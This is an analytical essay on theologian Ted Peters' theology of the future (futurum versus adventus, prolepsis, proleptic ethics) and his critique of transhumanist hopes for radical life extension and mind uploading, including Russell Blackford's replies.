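# Ted Peters on the Future as God's Gift and the Promise of Salvation by Technology

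## The future as God's gift: Peters' theology to 2000

Ted Peters (born 1941) is a Lutheran systematic theologian in Berkeley, California. A systematic theologian sets out Christian teaching as a connected whole, and Peters organises his account around the future. In this century he has also become a critic of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, by technology. He argues from a view, which long predates this criticism, that the world's final future comes from God and has already appeared once, ahead of time, in the resurrection of Jesus.

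Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the final destiny of persons and of the world. Christians hope for a new creation, the transformed world that God promises, in which God raises the dead. Peters says that human beings receive this final future rather than make it. He also wants them to work hard for peace, clean air and the poor in the meantime, and reconciling the two takes him some effort.

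According to Peters' *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), he studied at a Lutheran seminary in Ohio and for a year at Heidelberg, began his career at a church in Chicago, where he served from 1970 to 1972, and received his doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1973. His thesis was on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer and the theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg. In 1978 he moved to Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary and the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, where he taught until 2012. He belongs to the clergy of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America. He was a member of the World Future Society for a time, and in the 1970s he wrote articles such as "Future Consciousness and the Need for Theology" and "Values for a No-Growth Future".

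### Two kinds of future

The futurists of that decade used computers to project trends in population, pollution and resources. Their best-known work was *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 by the Club of Rome, an international think tank. In a 2023 Patheos post, *Ecotheology when It's "Time to Act"*, Peters summarizes their method as understanding, decision and control. They believed that if people understood the trends and made the right choices, humanity would gain control of its destiny. Peters doubted the promise of control but never the warnings, and he still treats climate scientists as prophets.

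Peters set out his view of the future in *Futures—Human and Divine* (1978). As Strand (1980) summarises it in *Book Reviews*, Peters works through the secular forecasters of the day, among them John Platt, who based a theory of technological progress on behaviourist psychology, and Victor Ferkiss, who expected a new stage of human development called "technological man". Peters finds no hope in what he calls *futurum*, the future that grows out of present causes, including human plans and technology. He contrasts it with *adventus*, the future that comes to the world from God and that nothing already in existence produces. Population curves and vaccines belong to futurum. The resurrection of the dead is the standard case of adventus, since nothing in a corpse tends towards new life. Strand admired the attempt but thought the book weaker on solutions.

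Peters had learned to think this way partly from Jürgen Moltmann, the German Protestant theologian whose *Theology of Hope* appeared in 1964. According to Fortress Press's introduction to a selection from the book, Moltmann wrote it in response to the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who hoped for a transformed world without God. Moltmann took up this hope but tied it to the God of the Bible, and he complained that the church had treated eschatology as an appendix to its teaching. He believed that God's reign enters history from the future and pulls history forward, and he called this an adventus (Presbyterian Outlook, *Jurgen Moltmann theologian of hope and transformation*, 2025). Rojas Contreras (2025), in *The Future of Hope*, treats "the future of Christ" as the basic idea of Moltmann's book and adventus as the way to understand it.

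One early reader saw what this implied for believers in technology. Christianity Today's *What Kind of Hope Is Adequate?* (1971) drew from Moltmann a contrast between "scientific and technical millenarianism", which looks for the end of history within history, and a hope that rests on the resurrection. Millenarianism is the expectation of a perfect age on earth. The criticism Peters would later make was therefore available well before there was a significant transhumanist movement.

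### The end of history, early

Peters owes more to Pannenberg, a German Lutheran. Peters (2001) sets out the argument clearly in *Eschatology*. What a thing is depends on the whole it belongs to. The meaning of a moment depends on the life around it, and the meaning of a life depends on the history of the cosmos. But that history is not whole until it ends, so no one can settle what each thing essentially was before then.

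Christians say one part of the end has already happened. The raising of the dead belongs to the last day, so if God raised Jesus, an event from the end of history took place in the middle of it. Peters uses Pannenberg's word *prolepsis* for a future reality that becomes present in advance in a concrete event. In *How My Mind Has Not Changed, Yet Changed* (2024), he explains it through Paul's description of the risen Christ as the "first fruits" of the dead. The comparison works because the first sheaf of a harvest is already grain. Reading Religion's *The Futurist Theology of Ted Peters* (2019) uses the more modern comparison of a film preview, which also consists of pieces of the film itself.

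*The Importance of Eschatology to Christian Theology* lists Peters among the scholars who conclude from the resurrection of Jesus that the new creation is this world transformed. It contrasts this idea with two others: that God will scrap the world and start again from nothing, and that natural processes will carry the world to its goal unaided. Peters has to reject both, because nothing people do now would last if God started again, and adventus would be no different from futurum if natural processes were enough.

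All of this depends on Jesus' resurrection having happened. If he did not rise, there has been no advance instalment of the future, and adventus is only a hope. Peters took up the historical question early, in a 1973 article called "Jesus' Resurrection: An Historical Event Without Analogy", but a reader who rejects the resurrection has little reason to accept the theology he builds on it.

The German-American theologian Paul Tillich had called God the "ground of being", a depth beneath everything that exists. Influenced by Pannenberg and the American Lutheran Carl Braaten, Peters turned this picture "sideways", putting the future in place of the depth. He argues that God creates from the future, and that the first thing God did for the universe was to give it a future. In later work he called this thesis retroactive ontology. Process and Faith's *God as the Power of the Future* (2012) places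 the idea that the future exercises power on the present at the fringes of science, philosophy and theology.

The thesis also makes the two kinds of future harder to distinguish. If God opens up each next moment, then an engineer's new device also depends on God giving the future, and futurum is never purely the product of past causes. Only the final transformation, which no sequence of next moments would ever produce, remains unique to adventus.

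### How prolepsis orders the doctrines

Peters' main book is *God—The World's Future*, a textbook of systematic theology that he published in 1992 and revised in 2000 and 2015. According to its publisher, the book's framework is that the gospel announces the "pre-actualization" of the future consummation of all things in Jesus Christ. The contents of the third edition reflect this framework. Only one of the fourteen chapters, the eleventh, is about eschatology, but eschatology also shapes the chapters on either side.

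Peters discusses creation under the heading "continuing creation" because he thinks God will not finish creating until the world is redeemed. His chapter on human nature, "Becoming human and unbecoming evil", treats humanity as something people have yet to reach. The chapters on Christ and the chapter on justification (God's acceptance of sinners by grace) are in a part called "The foretaste of new creation". The Holy Spirit and the church follow under "The life of the new creation", and ethics comes last, under "Proleptic co-creation".

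Stewart, in *Book Reviews*, recalls that prominent theologians hailed the book's first edition as the first consciously postmodern systematic theology, and he finds the second only 19 pages longer, with its proleptic focus intact. Peters puts forward, as a hypothesis, a kind of universalism, the view that God will save everyone. Stewart objects that Peters finds three irreconcilable strands in the Bible on this question and resolves them by conjecture, despite insisting elsewhere that theology must interpret scripture. The objection is fair as a point of method, but one can see why someone who thinks of salvation as sheer gift would be drawn to universalism. Because Peters centres his scheme on the resurrection, he also says less about the cross, a weakness in his doctrine of Christ that Lauri Jäntti stresses in his study of Peters.

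### Why the present moment is not enough

Hinlicky (2017), in *Cross, Contestation and Consummation*, traces Peters' approach to Tillich's "method of correlation", which pairs the questions people find in their own existence with answers from Christian symbols. Peters agrees that Tillich inspired him, but he breaks with Tillich in a paper he gave to a Tillich conference in June 1999 and published in 2001.

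Tillich begins with death. When people look ahead and see that they will end, they suffer what he calls ontological shock, and ask why they are here if they came from nothing and will return to nothing. They commonly escape the shock by counting on a long life before death or by believing in a life after it. Tillich regards both as denial, and thinks the second goes beyond "the limits of essentially justified hope". For him, eternal life lies "above" time or in its depths, rather than in a later stretch of time. A person meets it in the present, so he calls it the "eternal now".

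Peters finds two flaws. The first concerns the Bible. The New Testament's central symbol is the resurrection of the dead, and it is hard to see what that could mean if not life after death. Paul tells the baptised that they can walk in newness of life now, but in the same chapter he writes that they *will be* united with Christ in a resurrection like his, and the Greek verb is in the future tense. On Peters' reading, the present experience draws its power from the promised resurrection and would lose that power without it.

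The second flaw is in the logic. Tillich reasons that time is finite, that finite things end, and that people must therefore accept mortality. Peters follows Pannenberg in answering that finite does not have to mean mortal. A creature could have limits and be one particular person without dying. "End" can also mean either a finish or a goal. If eternity is the whole of time gathered up and healed, then the end of time fulfils what came before it. Peters then combines Tillich's contrast of being and nonbeing with Pannenberg's stress on the end. He concludes that to lose one's future is to die and that "to be is to have a future," a formula on which much of his later work depends.

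This seems right as a criticism of Tillich's reading of Paul, but it is less successful against Tillich's suspicion that belief in a hereafter is a projection of human wishes. Peters can show that Paul hoped for resurrection, and that an immortal finite creature is conceivable, without showing that the hope is justified or that any such creature will exist. He more or less admits this when he calls the promise audacious and says it may look unrealistic to a reasonable person. In the end he again relies on Easter to support it.

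The essay makes clear that Peters does not think people should accept death. So if he objects in later disputes to those who want to abolish death by technology, he cannot be objecting to their wish to end it.

### From the kingdom back to the present

Peters had been working on the ethics of this theology since at least 1978, when he read a paper on "proleptic ethics" to the College Theology Society. The mature version is a chapter of *God—The World's Future*, and the chapter circulates online as *An Exploration of Proleptic Ethics*. The online text appears to be from the first edition, and its examples date from that period, when apartheid was still in force in South Africa. The wording may differ in later editions.

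Proleptic ethics means acting now in ways that anticipate the promised kingdom of God, without claiming to bring it about. It starts from the Lutheran doctrine of justification. Because God already accepts people for Christ's sake, nothing they do can raise their standing with him, so they are free to help others for their own sake. Peters calls such people created co-creators, creatures God calls to share in continuing creation. Since creation is unfinished, he is wary of fixed rules. He wants people to ask which action will serve the long-range good of the whole, and to make new laws where the old ones fail.

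Peters then reasons backwards from what God has promised to what people ought to do today. If there will be no war or hunger in God's future, people should stop waging war and feed the hungry now. He borrows the feminist theologian Letty Russell's term "advent shock" for the discomfort of seeing the present world beside the promised one.

Peters argues here, as he did in 1978, that the vision of the kingdom stimulates action rather than sedating people. He raises and answers the objection, long made by Marxists, that people who fix their eyes on heaven will neglect the earth. For support he cites mostly liberation theologians. James Cone argued that belief in resurrection lets oppressed people see how wrong their situation is and fight against long odds, and Allan Boesak, who opposed apartheid, read New Testament eschatology as a call to arms. Peters also quotes C. S. Lewis's claim that the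 Christians who did most for this world were those who thought most about the next.

This shows that strong eschatology and political energy can go together, but not that the first usually produces the second. Peters himself mentions fundamentalists as the counterexample. They have plenty of eschatology, but they endorse things as they are while they wait for God to remove them from the earth. They differ from Cone in what they expect. People who expect God to rescue souls from a doomed planet have little reason to mend it, whereas hope for the redemption of the whole creation gives some reason to. So Peters' answer works for his own kind of hope, which is probably all he needs, but Lewis's sweeping historical claim would need evidence that the chapter does not supply.

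For a programme he goes back to Moltmann. In 1969 Moltmann had remarked that the church's words for change, such as revolution, renewal, revival and reformation, all look to the past, and he proposed "provolution" instead, a change that dreams forward. Peters takes the hint and lists seven principles that begin with "pro":

- project a vision of the coming new order
- promote a sense of global community
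- provide for posterity
- protect human dignity
- proffer the distinction between needs and wants
- propose alliances
- profess faith

These are "middle axioms", which stand between the general command to love and a particular decision, such as one about a budget. The 1978 book had six such tasks. One, which the later list omits, was to proclaim pardon and comfort when people fail to achieve by themselves what the vision requires.

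The first principle leads to the second serious objection. Peters himself describes the coming order as a single planetary society, devoted to the will of God and ecologically sustainable, that protects rights and dignity, meets everyone's basic needs and cares for later generations. This looks like a human blueprint for the kingdom, and anyone who thought people could build it would be Pelagian. Pelagianism, named after the monk Pelagius, who was active around 400, is the view that people can achieve salvation by their own effort, which Lutherans consider one of the worst errors a person can hold.

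Peters holds that ethical action responds to God's promise and does not fulfil it. "There is no hidden Pelagian agenda here," he writes. But he adds that "the what of the kingdom is what we do", since the kingdom will consist of the history people are now living through, once it is redeemed. He also thinks that professing the faith may help to bring about fragments of the new order early.

Peters can say all of this about the resurrection, because human lives supply what God will raise, but no amount of good conduct raises anybody. For the social order, the distinction between God's gift and human work is much less clear. Apart from united devotion to God, the features on his list are things that governments and movements could attempt, and a just and sustainable society that people had organised for themselves would look, from outside, a lot like the one he describes. Peters maintains the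 distinction here by warning that nobody may identify a political system, or even the church, with the kingdom, because those who claim finality for their own work end in tyranny.

That warning owes as much to Peters' view of human beings as to his view of the future. In his parish he had found that appeals to white members' goodness did more for racial integration than calls to repent, and he wanted to believe in moral progress. By his own account, the two world wars and, later, the setbacks over racism in America persuaded him otherwise. By 1994 he had written a book on sin. He therefore distrusted a paradise built by humans both because he thought people could not create the final future and because he did not trust them to try.

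Some of the practical duties, such as those to posterity, need rather little of this theology. In 1981 Peters had a small grant from the US Department of Energy to study the ethics of siting nuclear waste, and the chapter reflects that work. Most fission products take 700 to 1,000 years to decay to manageable levels, while plutonium-239 stays dangerous for 250,000. The people who choose a site will be dead for nearly all of that time. Peters asks whether they would have wanted their own ancestors to leave them such waste, and proposes an endowment, funded from present profits, to maintain the sites for centuries. Eschatology gives him a reason to count distant generations as members of one community, but an atheist could reach the same sensible proposal from the golden rule.

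### Dignity, now and later

Peters uses "dignity" in Immanuel Kant's sense, which requires treating each person as an end and never merely as a means. He does not quite accept the usual view since the Enlightenment that dignity is inherent in everyone. The world economy, for example, treats a poor labourer as a replaceable part, and so in practice as a means. In Peters' view, people come to have a sense of their own worth because somebody first respects, loves or serves them, so someone has to confer dignity on them before they can own it.

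Peters argues that dignity should be conferred on the labourer because of what she will be, even if nothing in her present condition displays it: "Today dignity is conferred. Tomorrow it will be inherent." The Bible says God made human beings in his image. Peters identifies that image with Christ, and he holds that who people are depends on who they will become, new creatures in Christ. In his view, God has already treated people as ends, in the incarnation and on the cross, so others should treat the labourer now according to the standing she will have in the future.

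The pattern resembles the Lutheran doctrine of justification, in which God counts sinners righteous before they are so. Peters uses the traditional word for this, "impute", when he speaks of the dignity of the poor. In *Back to God's Future* (2012), Jacobson and Pryor's collection of essays by colleagues for Peters' retirement, David Balch and Adam Pryor write that in everyday life, treating another person as valuable allows her to claim value for herself. They add that those who confer value in this way take part in the world's transformation.

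Peters develops this point by criticizing John Cobb and Charles Birch, ecological thinkers who held that richer experience has more value. They accepted that people may therefore differ in intrinsic value. Peters fears that in a famine, a ruthless government could use such differences to decide whom to let die, ranking the poor lowest because their lives offer less richness of experience. He grants that Cobb and Birch do not intend this. His own account rules out such a ranking because the promised dignity does not depend on anyone's present condition.

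But if dignity is something that others confer, they can also withhold it, and Peters does say that victims of injustice lack actual dignity. His defence has to be that God confers dignity first, and that this stands whatever anyone else does. That works only if there is a God who has made such a promise. Peters accepts this, writing that without the promise the struggle for liberation would be an empty ideal that flies in the face of experience. A Kantian would reply that the labourer already has dignity as a rational being, and that her employer's failure to honour it takes none of it away. Peters cannot use that reply without giving up his claim that dignity depends on the future.

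## Anticipating Omega and the first dispute with transhumanists, 2006 to 2011

Soon after Peters moved to Berkeley, his colleague Robert John Russell founded the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS) there. Peters estimates that perhaps half of what he has published since is in this field, and the work brought him together with geneticists, stem cell researchers and astronomers. In *Anticipating Omega*, Peters (2006) tried to fit his theology of the future to these scientists' findings. Omega, the last letter of the Greek alphabet, stands for the end of history. According to the Center's announcement, CTNS's *Book Launch & Reception Anticipating Omega by Ted Peters* (2007), Peters asks how God's ultimate future fits alongside physics, evolutionary biology, genetics and forecasts of a post-human future.

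### Creation from the end

People often explain what a thing is by how it began. Peters calls this way of thinking "archonic", from a Greek word that means both beginning and rule. Creation myths do this, and he thinks the habit survives in science. In the 1990s, for example, some geneticists treated the genome as a blueprint of the person. He considers it a fallacy to assume that the first state of things fully explains the present one, because this rules out anything new in advance. He appeals to epigenetics, the study of how factors beyond the DNA sequence change what genes do. This supports his argument only weakly, since it mostly adds the environment to the list of past causes, and Peters admits that a determinist can accept both genetic and environmental causes.

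Peters starts instead from God's gift of each next moment, without which everything would cease. The gift also frees the world from being fully determined by its past. Past causes limit what can happen next but leave several possibilities open, and free creatures help decide which come about. Peters insists that these decisions are real causes, whereas the medieval Muslim theologian al-Ghazali denied that creatures cause anything. Since God has not finished creating, Peters takes the verdict "very good" in Genesis to describe the completed creation.

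Retroactive ontology is the thesis that things receive their being and meaning from this future as well as from their past. Suppose two strangers talk on a train and marry three years later. Their conversation was the start of a marriage, though nobody could have known it then. If they had never met again, it would have been a way to pass the time, so later events determined what the conversation was. Peters thinks something like this holds for the whole of history. He says that even Easter takes its essence from the kingdom that is still to come.

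The example is easier to accept than the thesis. The wedding determines how we describe the train journey, but the journey would have taken place without it. Peters wants the future to give things their being as well as their meaning, and it is hard to see how something that does not yet exist could give anything. He is not entirely consistent about whether the thesis reverses causation. In 2024 he speaks of a "reversal of causation", but elsewhere he says the thesis almost, but not quite, reverses cause and effect.

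Peters's best answer is probably that God does the acting. God gives the future, and a giver can exist before the gift arrives. But then God acts now, with a purpose in mind, as most Christians have always believed, and the phrase "from the future" adds an image but no explanation. Peters could also appeal to the view he takes from Pannenberg, that God's eternity embraces the whole of time, so the end is already real to God. But an end that is already real seems already settled, and Peters wants a future in which people's decisions matter. He could say that creatures supply the history and God guarantees its transformation. This seems coherent, but it is much less startling than the claim that the future causes the past.

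His colleagues took the thesis seriously. *Anticipating God's New Creation* (Pryor and Jacobson, 2016), a second collection in Peters' honour, gave it its own section, with a response from Peters. The title of Russell's essay in the collection, "Hummingbirds Make Stars Possible", reverses the usual order, in which stars had to forge the heavier elements before birds could exist.

Two of the nine chapters of *Anticipating Omega* have the title "The post-human soul". They follow chapters on grace, genes and evolution, so Peters deals with the natural history of the species before he turns to the posthuman, the enhanced or machine successor to present humanity that transhumanists expect. Peters holds that nobody's nature is complete until God completes the creation. It follows that neither the present human body nor any engineered successor can be the finished human being. Peters therefore has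 reason to deny that technology could perfect human biology, though not to defend that biology as it stands.

### A universe that runs down

If everything gets its being from the future, it matters a great deal what the future holds. Cosmologists predict that the stars will burn out and the universe will become too cold and empty for life, because its expansion is speeding up and its usable energy is running down, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. In 1993 Peters conceded that if this future came to pass, "we would have proof that our faith has been in vain". There would then be no God, or at least not the God in whom followers of Jesus have put their faith. Theologians rarely say so plainly what would prove them wrong, though no one would be alive to observe this outcome.

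Peters cannot avoid the difficulty by saying that science and theology deal with separate matters. *Prolepticism* (Jäntti, 2017) examines his thought as a single system of theology, science and ethics. In a review of the study for Reading Religion, John King explains that Peters rejects the "two-language view", on which neither field has any bearing on the other. Peters expects them to converge eventually because they study the same reality.

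Jäntti thinks Peters slips back into the two-language view when he argues against Intelligent Design, the claim that living things show scientific evidence of a designer. Peters says that science can find no purpose within nature, though God has a purpose for nature. King replies that chemists and biologists also describe the same organism in different terms, yet their fields stay in contact. This answers Jäntti well, but it leaves Peters open to challenge from cosmologists, because if theology and cosmology describe one universe, their accounts of its future ought to agree.

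Russell credits Peters with honesty about the problem but finds no detailed answer in his work, and offers his own. In his view, the laws of nature describe regularities and do not compel events. The regularities hold because God acts faithfully, and God remains free to act in a new way. Russell believes God did so at Easter, which he calls the first instance of a new law of nature, under which the dead rise. He therefore thinks cosmologists are right about what would have happened if God had left the universe alone, but that their forecast does not apply because God has begun to transform the universe and will finish the work. Russell adds that God must have made the present universe with the features this transformation requires, and he looks for some of them in physics, especially in theories of time.

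This does remove the contradiction. A surveyor who predicts that an empty house will fall down within fifty years has made no mistake if somebody buys and repairs it, but the survey gives no reason to expect a buyer. According to King, Jäntti concludes that the appeal to divine intervention only underscores how far apart the two accounts are, and King agrees. They seem to be right. Someone who already believes in the resurrection can keep Peters' eschatology without denying anything astronomers have observed, but everyone else still has only the scientific forecast to rely on.

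The South African theologian Klaus Nürnberger sees eschatology as a protest against the state of the world, made in trust that God's goodness will triumph, and would rather not treat it as a forecast. Peters cannot accept this, because his position requires that adventus will happen.

The same physics is a problem for anyone who hopes technology will let them live for ever. A cure for ageing might postpone death for a very long time, but an ageless body still needs somewhere warm to live. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could continue without end in a cooling universe if it is really information processing and can exist without biology. John Barrow and Frank Tipler later worked out a similar scheme for a universe that eventually collapses, though the evidence now counts against such a collapse. Unless something like Dyson's idea works, technology can lengthen life but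 not make it everlasting. So physics gives some support to Peters's claim that futurum cannot deliver what Christians hope for, but it doesn't support adventus.

### Christ and the commandments

Jäntti thinks prolepsis works well for the doctrine of creation and for ethics, but badly for the doctrine of Christ. In his view, Peters learns little from it about who Jesus was, the cross or the second coming. Jäntti also sees a danger of adoptionism, the ancient heresy that Jesus was a man whom God adopted as his Son. King answers that in Peters' system the resurrection reveals retroactively that Jesus was both divine and human. He adds that the system fits an old account of the atonement, in which Christ saves people by defeating death and evil.

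King's treatment of Jesus' nature is a little hasty. If Easter only revealed what Jesus already was, then it changed what people knew, and nothing about Jesus changed retroactively. If Easter made it true that he had been the Son of God all along, Peters does avoid adoptionism, since there was never a time when Jesus was not the Son. But Peters then needs the strong, hard-to-explain version of retroactive ontology, in which a later event gives an earlier one its being.

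Jäntti takes Peters' wariness of fixed ethical rules to mean that he has no fixed norms at all, and calls his ethics situational and pragmatic. King objects that Jäntti has not explored Peters' view of the Ten Commandments, and so gives the false impression that Peters dispenses with God's law. King also wishes Jäntti had discussed original sin at more length, because some readers might think Peters believes in human goodness.

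That omission matters more than it may seem. According to King, Jäntti also presents Peters as teaching that people take part with God in redeeming the cosmos, partly through their scientific work. A religious transhumanist could agree with nearly all of that. When Peters later argued with transhumanists directly, he mainly accused them of forgetting sin.

### Is it naive to expect progress?

In June 2008 the Metanexus Institute, an American organisation concerned with science and religion, devoted an issue of its online journal *The Global Spiral* to transhumanism. The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson edited the issue, and Peters contributed "Transhumanism and the Posthuman Future: Will Technological Progress Get Us There?" According to Metanexus' *Humans Plus or Minus*, the issue was uniformly critical and provoked transhumanists who thought the contributors had misrepresented them. The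 transhumanists answered in a second issue in February 2009. Peters' essay appeared again in 2011 in *H±: Transhumanism and Its Critics*, a book drawn largely from the two issues.

Peters wanted researchers in genetics and nanotechnology to keep developing enhancements, provided they watched for possible destructive uses. He also told transhumanists that they were wrong to expect religion to obstruct their work. God says in Isaiah, "I am about to do a new thing", and Christian hospitals make extensive use of advanced technology.

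Peters objected to the transhumanists' trust in progress, which he thought naive because it ignored the human tendency to turn good into evil. He gave the example of computer viruses, which people write purely to destroy. He also expected individuals and companies to use new technologies for their own advantage.

Peters also wrote that theologians criticise transhumanists for thinking technology can accomplish a transformation that only "the eschatological act of a gracious and loving God" can achieve. This objection differs from the worry that people will misuse their power, because it holds that they will never have enough power for such a transformation. Sinful people might well cure ageing, but no one could raise the dead, however good they were.

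Peters brings the two complaints closer together in a 2009 conference paper, *Perils and Promises in the Transhumanist Vision*. He calls the transhumanist vision inspiring, including radical life extension (using medicine to keep the biological body alive indefinitely) and cybernetic immortality (transferring the mind to a computer so that it survives). But he warns that the capacity for sabotage, domination and war grows along with technology. "Progress will not cure us of sin," he writes. "Only divine grace can do that." The title of his 2011 essay "Progress and Provolution" pairs progress with the word he had borrowed from Moltmann.

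Peters gives a fuller reason in his work on retroactive ontology. He says the kingdom cannot grow out of present causes because sin has corrupted all of them and they cannot shed the corruption. So he denies that technology can bring about a perfected world partly because of sin, and not only because of his doctrine of the future. A transhumanist might reply that sympathy and self-control are human traits too, and that technology could improve them. Peters would presumably answer that the people designing the improvements are sinners too.

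### Blackford's reply

The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford, an atheist and the editor of a journal that transhumanists often wrote for, responded within weeks. In *Transhumanist theology*, Blackford (2008) judged Peters' article the best of the six in the issue and agreed with its practical advice. His main objection was that a transhumanist could give the same advice, so it could not be a criticism of transhumanism. He urged Peters to become a friend of the movement and to criticise particular people and ideas where he had to.

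Blackford's full reply followed in the transhumanists' own issue of the journal. In Metanexus' *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, he reconstructs Peters' argument roughly like this:

1. Transhumanists rely on futurum and not on adventus.
2. Anyone who relies on futurum must believe in a doctrine of progress.
3. Such a doctrine is naive.
4. So transhumanists are naive.

Blackford grants that most transhumanists expect the future to come from natural causes without God's help, but he denies that this commits them to believing in progress. New knowledge and technology have transformed societies over the last three or four centuries. Someone could rely on futurum to bring more of the same without thinking that it will all be for the better, and could even be terrified of it.

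This seems to me a decisive objection to the second premise, and what transhumanists have written about themselves mostly supports Blackford. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, lists the ten attitudes on which transhumanists most agreed in a 2005 survey. One was that human progress will come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention or grace. That is futurum without adventus, as Peters said, but a person could agree and still expect the accomplishments to run out. In *Rational Capitulationism*, published by IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, Verdoux argues that one can reject the idea that technology makes human life better and still think people ought to create posthumans.

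Some transhumanists did hold the position Peters attacked, however, so his charge of naivety may be fair to them even if it is not fair to the movement as a whole. In a later essay Hughes, himself a transhumanist, describes the movement as torn between faith in inevitable progress and awareness that each new technology may bring as many risks as benefits. Peters had based his picture of transhumanism largely on the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the writer Simon Young. Blackford complains that neither speaks for the movement, which has no agreed creed beyond the idea that enhancing human capacities is desirable, within limits.

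Blackford also thinks Peters is too gloomy about people. Blackford argues that most computer users do not write viruses and regard those who do as pests, that acting out of self-interest is not in itself a sin, and that society would be impossible if people were as bad as Peters suggests. These points are reasonable, but they are not very reassuring about powerful technologies, because a few malicious people with the means can do enormous damage. The example of computer viruses also makes it hard to see that Peters does not think of sin only as malice, but finds it in the habit of drawing a line between good and evil and placing oneself on the good side, which cooperative people do too.

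Still, people can worry about misuse without a doctrine of sin. Blackford lists six "trite truths" about technology, including that people will sometimes use new technologies maliciously and will typically use them for their own ends. He thinks transhumanists usually leave such things unsaid because everyone knows them, and he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, who in 2002 had published a study of the ways humanity might become extinct. Blackford thinks Peters' conclusion, that people should go forward without presuming that progress is guaranteed, can stand "without any theological scaffolding".

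Blackford also has the stronger argument about religious opposition. Peters describes what he thinks Christian theology ought to be, but transhumanists have to worry about what influential Christians will do. Blackford cites the Catholic Church's continuing opposition to the contraceptive pill and past religious opposition to anaesthesia.

### What only God could do

Without the warning about misuse, Peters is left with the claim that some things are beyond any technology. Blackford says little about this, except that nobody has ever observed an event of the kind adventus requires. He hardly needs to say more, because most transhumanists do not promise a new creation in Peters' sense. Even a cure for ageing would do nothing for people who have already died, and Peters hopes that they too will be resurrected.

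Peters's eschatology therefore gives believers a reason not to mistake a very long life for salvation. It isn't an argument for anyone to abandon a particular technology, and it may even encourage invention. In *H+ 2*, a later post on Patheos, he writes that the release from past causes lets people, as created co-creators, advance "the progress of futurum". To argue that engineers should be careful, he also needs a claim about human nature.

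By 2020 he had come close to the role Blackford recommended. Peters (2020) calls himself "a transhumanist sympathizer" with a critical eye and applauds the effort to make a better future. But he worries that sin may steer technology towards destruction long before that future arrives.

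## Engineered immortality against resurrection, 2018 to 2024

In Patheos' *Radical Life Extension?* (2022), Peters asks readers to choose between natural death as the end of all consciousness, radical life extension in their present bodies, cybernetic immortality in a computer, and the resurrection of the body that Paul describes in 1 Corinthians 15. Peters (2018) had posed much the same choice in *Radical life extension, cybernetic immortality, and techno‐salvation. Really?*, which asked whether people should trust the promises of longevity researchers and transhumanists or God's promise to raise the dead, and what it would take for them to greet the end of life with contentment. "Techno-salvation" is his name for the hope that technology will deliver what religion calls salvation.

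Peters treats the first box fairly. He quotes the bioethicist Gilbert Meilaender, who regards ageing as a natural stage of life rather than a disease and recommends patience. But Peters is mainly interested in the other three boxes.

### Three ways of living on

The best-known advocate of radical life extension is the British researcher Aubrey de Grey. In 2009 he saw a good chance that science would defeat ageing entirely within a few decades. He relied on what he called longevity escape velocity, in which each new treatment gives people more extra years than researchers need to find the next one, so they never die of old age. He predicted that the average person would soon be able to expect to live at least 1,000 years. People could still die in accidents or by violence, and Villegas (2023), in *The desire to upload*, a dissertation on transhumanist hopes of immortality, notes that de Grey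 does not claim to prevent death altogether.

Kurzweil promised more in 2005, when he described scanning all the important details of a brain and recreating them in a powerful enough computer. He thought this would capture the person's memory, skills and personality, because he thinks of the mind as a pattern of information that does not depend on any particular material. He predicted that the Singularity, when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and improves itself, would come in about 2045. He also told his readers that they already had the means "to live long enough to live forever".

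Peters has wavered over whether life extension is feasible. In 2019 he accepted that researchers can intervene in the damage that causes ageing, and he wondered whether the transhumanists might be realistic. By 2022 he thought they probably were not. He had earlier been an ethics consultant to Geron, a stem cell company whose founder, Michael West, wanted to defeat death. In *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, a talk from about 2014, Peters recalls that most of Geron's scientists settled for trying to keep people healthy until they were 120. He is more sceptical about mind uploading, because he thinks human intelligence involves the whole body and its surroundings. He would object to both life extension and uploading even if they worked.

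| | Who acts | What survives | Does the person change morally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical life extension | Medical researchers | The present body, kept from ageing | No |
| Cybernetic immortality | Engineers | A pattern of information from the brain | No |
| Resurrection | God | Nothing by itself; God raises the dead person in a transformed body | Yes |

In Genesis, God expels Adam and Eve from the garden before they can eat from the Tree of Life and live forever. Peters takes this as an act of kindness, because immortal human beings would have gone on betraying and hurting one another without end. He therefore calls death God's gift, and he thinks life extension and uploading would undo that gift. He quotes the Buddhist scholar Neela Bhattacharya Saxena, who similarly thinks cybernetic immortality would only prolong a life of craving and frustration.

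This is surprising, because Peters had earlier criticised Tillich for telling people to accept their mortality. The two positions are consistent if death is a gift only to sinners, since a creature without sin could live for ever without harm. But in that case, Peters' objection to an endless earthly life comes mainly from his account of sin and very little from his doctrine of the future.

The objection also proves less than Peters wants. De Grey's thousand-year-olds would die eventually, so their sins would last longer but not forever. Nor does death end evil in the world, because new sinners are always being born. The worry that a tyrant might never die is more practical and doesn't depend on theology. A few verses after the passage Peters quotes, Paul expects some believers to be alive on the last day and to be changed without dying. If God can do that, God can also help a person who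 has avoided death for a thousand years.

The middle column has a difficulty too. Peters compares uploading to the philosopher René Descartes' belief that the soul can leave the body, and jokingly calls it a "soulectomy". He insists that body, soul and intelligence all die. But if nothing of the person survives, God has to make that person again, which raises the same question people ask about uploads: is the result the same person or a very good copy? Peters answers with Paul's image of a seed that goes into the ground and comes up as a plant. A seed only looks dead, though, so the image implies a continuity that total death would seem to rule out. He could say that God's knowledge of the person is enough, but then it would be harder to explain why a perfect record in a computer could never be enough.

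### What only God could give

Peters has two arguments against techno-salvation, and he often runs them together. The first applies his distinction between futurum, which grows out of present causes, and adventus, which comes from God. In the talk, his example of futurum is his father, a General Motors engineer, designing new hood latches. His post on Patheos about the "truly human" uses the distinction against transhumanists, roughly as follows:

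1. Whatever people make with technology grows out of present causes, so it belongs to futurum.
2. The transformation people need, in which God raises the dead and does away with evil, can come only as adventus.
3. So technology cannot bring about that transformation.

The conclusion follows, but no atheist will accept the second premise. Villegas concludes that the real conflict between Christian theology and transhumanism is over supernaturalism, by which he means how much God intervenes in history and directs it. He thinks transhumanists could find common ground with Christians who are naturalists. His conclusion seems right about this argument.

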